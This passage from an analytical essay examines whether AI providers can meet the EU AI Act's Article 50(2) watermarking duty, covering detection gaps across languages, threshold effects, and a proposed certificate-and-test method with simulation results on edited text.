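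No language consistently had the worst detection rate, and English did not always have the best. With one watermark designed to survive translation, the detector found 82% of a base model's marked Hindi texts but only 17% of its marked English ones. Differences in detection rates tended to follow language families more closely than chance would explain. But six of the eight families had only one language in the test, so the Turkish result, for example, may not apply to related languages.

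Some apparent failures came from the threshold rather than the watermark. A green-list variant on one base model had a detection rate of 0% when all languages shared one threshold and 80% when each had its own. Text in the wrong language had pushed the shared threshold far too high. Separate thresholds made almost no difference for SynthID-Text, so its gaps need another solution.

The eleven languages include only five of the EU's 24 official ones: English, Dutch, French, Spanish and Portuguese. A provider cannot use these results to show that its watermark works in Polish, Greek or Finnish. The Code calls for tests across different kinds of content but does not require results for each language.

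Much less is known about images. Nemecek and colleagues found no published study of whether image watermarks work equally well across different kinds of content, such as calligraphy, textile patterns or pictures of people with different skin tones. They cite a study in which JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of face recognition more for people with darker skin. That is a reason to run such tests on watermarks, but not evidence that watermarks have the same problem.

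### Can providers meet the duty?

Error rates like these raise the question of whether providers can do what Article 50(2) requires. *Transparency as Architecture*, which appeared before the final Code and Guidelines, finds structural gaps between the law and the technology. Delbianco and colleagues, writing after both were final, argue that providers can meet the duty if they state and test what their marks can do.

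*Transparency as Architecture* bases its argument on two cases. In the first, a company generates synthetic data to train other AI models. The paper interprets Article 50(2) as requiring both a mark that people can understand and one that machines can read. It warns that a model trained on the data may learn a visible mark as part of the subject, and suggests offering a marked version for people and a clean one for training.

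This reading doesn't fit the text of the Article, which requires machine-readable marks and leaves visible labels to deployers. The worry about training data is still reasonable, because models can also learn invisible watermarks. The Guidelines probably exempt training data that stays within a closed development process, but a company that publishes a collection of AI-generated photographs would normally have to mark the images.

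The second case is a fact-checking tool that drafts a verdict and an explanation, which a journalist then rewrites. The paper correctly argues that the tool cannot rely on the exception for editing, because it writes new text and judges whether claims are true. But the paper is wrong to treat the loss of the watermark during rewriting as a conflict with the law. Article 50(2) makes the provider responsible for the system's output, so a provider that delivers a properly marked draft does not break the law when a journalist replaces most of the words.

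The paper's objection about reliability has a similar weakness, because Article 50(2) requires the marking solution to be reliable, not the model's answers. The paper notes that models give different answers to the same question, but a provider can measure a detector's error rates however much the answers vary, and text watermarks depend on that variation.

When a person and a model write alternate sentences of a plain-text article, no established format records who wrote each one. A watermark detector may find the model's longer passages, but it will miss short ones and cannot identify the human author.

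Delbianco and colleagues interpret the qualifications in the Act to mean that it requires an adequate system under stated conditions, not a definite answer about every item. They propose that a provider publish a certificate before launch, listing the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing it has tested, including those where detection fails. Each check would produce a signed report with one of three results: "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive".

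The provider first collects marked and unmarked texts of the same kind as the disputed one. Software then tests whether the disputed text's score is unusually high for unmarked text and whether it is unusually low for marked text. It reports "supported" if only the first is true and "not supported" if only the second is true. If both or neither are true, the result is inconclusive. In the main tests, the error limits were 1% for wrongly attributing a watermark and 10% for wrongly ruling one out. A 1% limit requires at least 99 sample texts.

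Delbianco and colleagues tested the method in a small simulation where an editor randomly replaces tokens in text carrying a single-round tournament watermark.

| Text length | Tokens replaced | Marked texts reported as "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 10% | 24% |
| 3,200 tokens | 10% | 90% |
| 1,600 tokens | None | 88% |
| 1,600 tokens | 40% | 3% |

Results were inconclusive for about two thirds of the short marked texts. Reporting "inconclusive" is less misleading than reporting "no watermark found", which a reader could take to mean that a person wrote the text. False reports are still a problem when watermarks are rare, because a 1% limit on wrong attributions allows nine false reports among 900 unmarked essays.

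The simulation also shows how a provider could overstate robustness. If an editor replaces a share $\delta$ of the tokens and each score depends on five tokens, a share $(1-\delta)^5$ of the scores survives. The detector cannot tell which ones these are, so the damaged scores dilute the rest, and the text length it needs grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\delta)^{10}}$$

With 10% of tokens replaced, a text must be almost three times as long for its mark to be detected with the same confidence. A provider that merely counted the surviving scores would conclude that a 4,000-token text could withstand 36% replacement, but the limit in the simulation was 20%. An authority could catch this error by running the test itself.

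The proposal's main weakness is that the sample texts must resemble the disputed one, including in how heavily it was edited, which a teacher rarely knows. When Delbianco and colleagues replaced 15% of the tokens in marked texts and compared the results with unedited samples, the method wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of cases. The simulation also leaves out paraphrasing and translation, which do the most damage to real watermarks.

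Delbianco and colleagues conclude that "a duty to mark is not a warranty of detectability". This is a sensible reading of the robustness and reliability requirements, but it goes further than the wording of the Article, which applies the feasibility limit to the quality of the solution and not to the duty to make outputs detectable. A court could accept that a watermark disappears after heavy editing and still find a breach if the detector missed most of the provider's unedited output.

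Their approach nevertheless fits the law better than the claim that structural obstacles prevent compliance, because it gives authorities something to test. As Delbianco and colleagues acknowledge, it also leaves providers with an awkward incentive. Under the Code, a provider may restrict access to its text detector while detection remains unreliable, and how long it remains unreliable depends partly on the provider's own investment.
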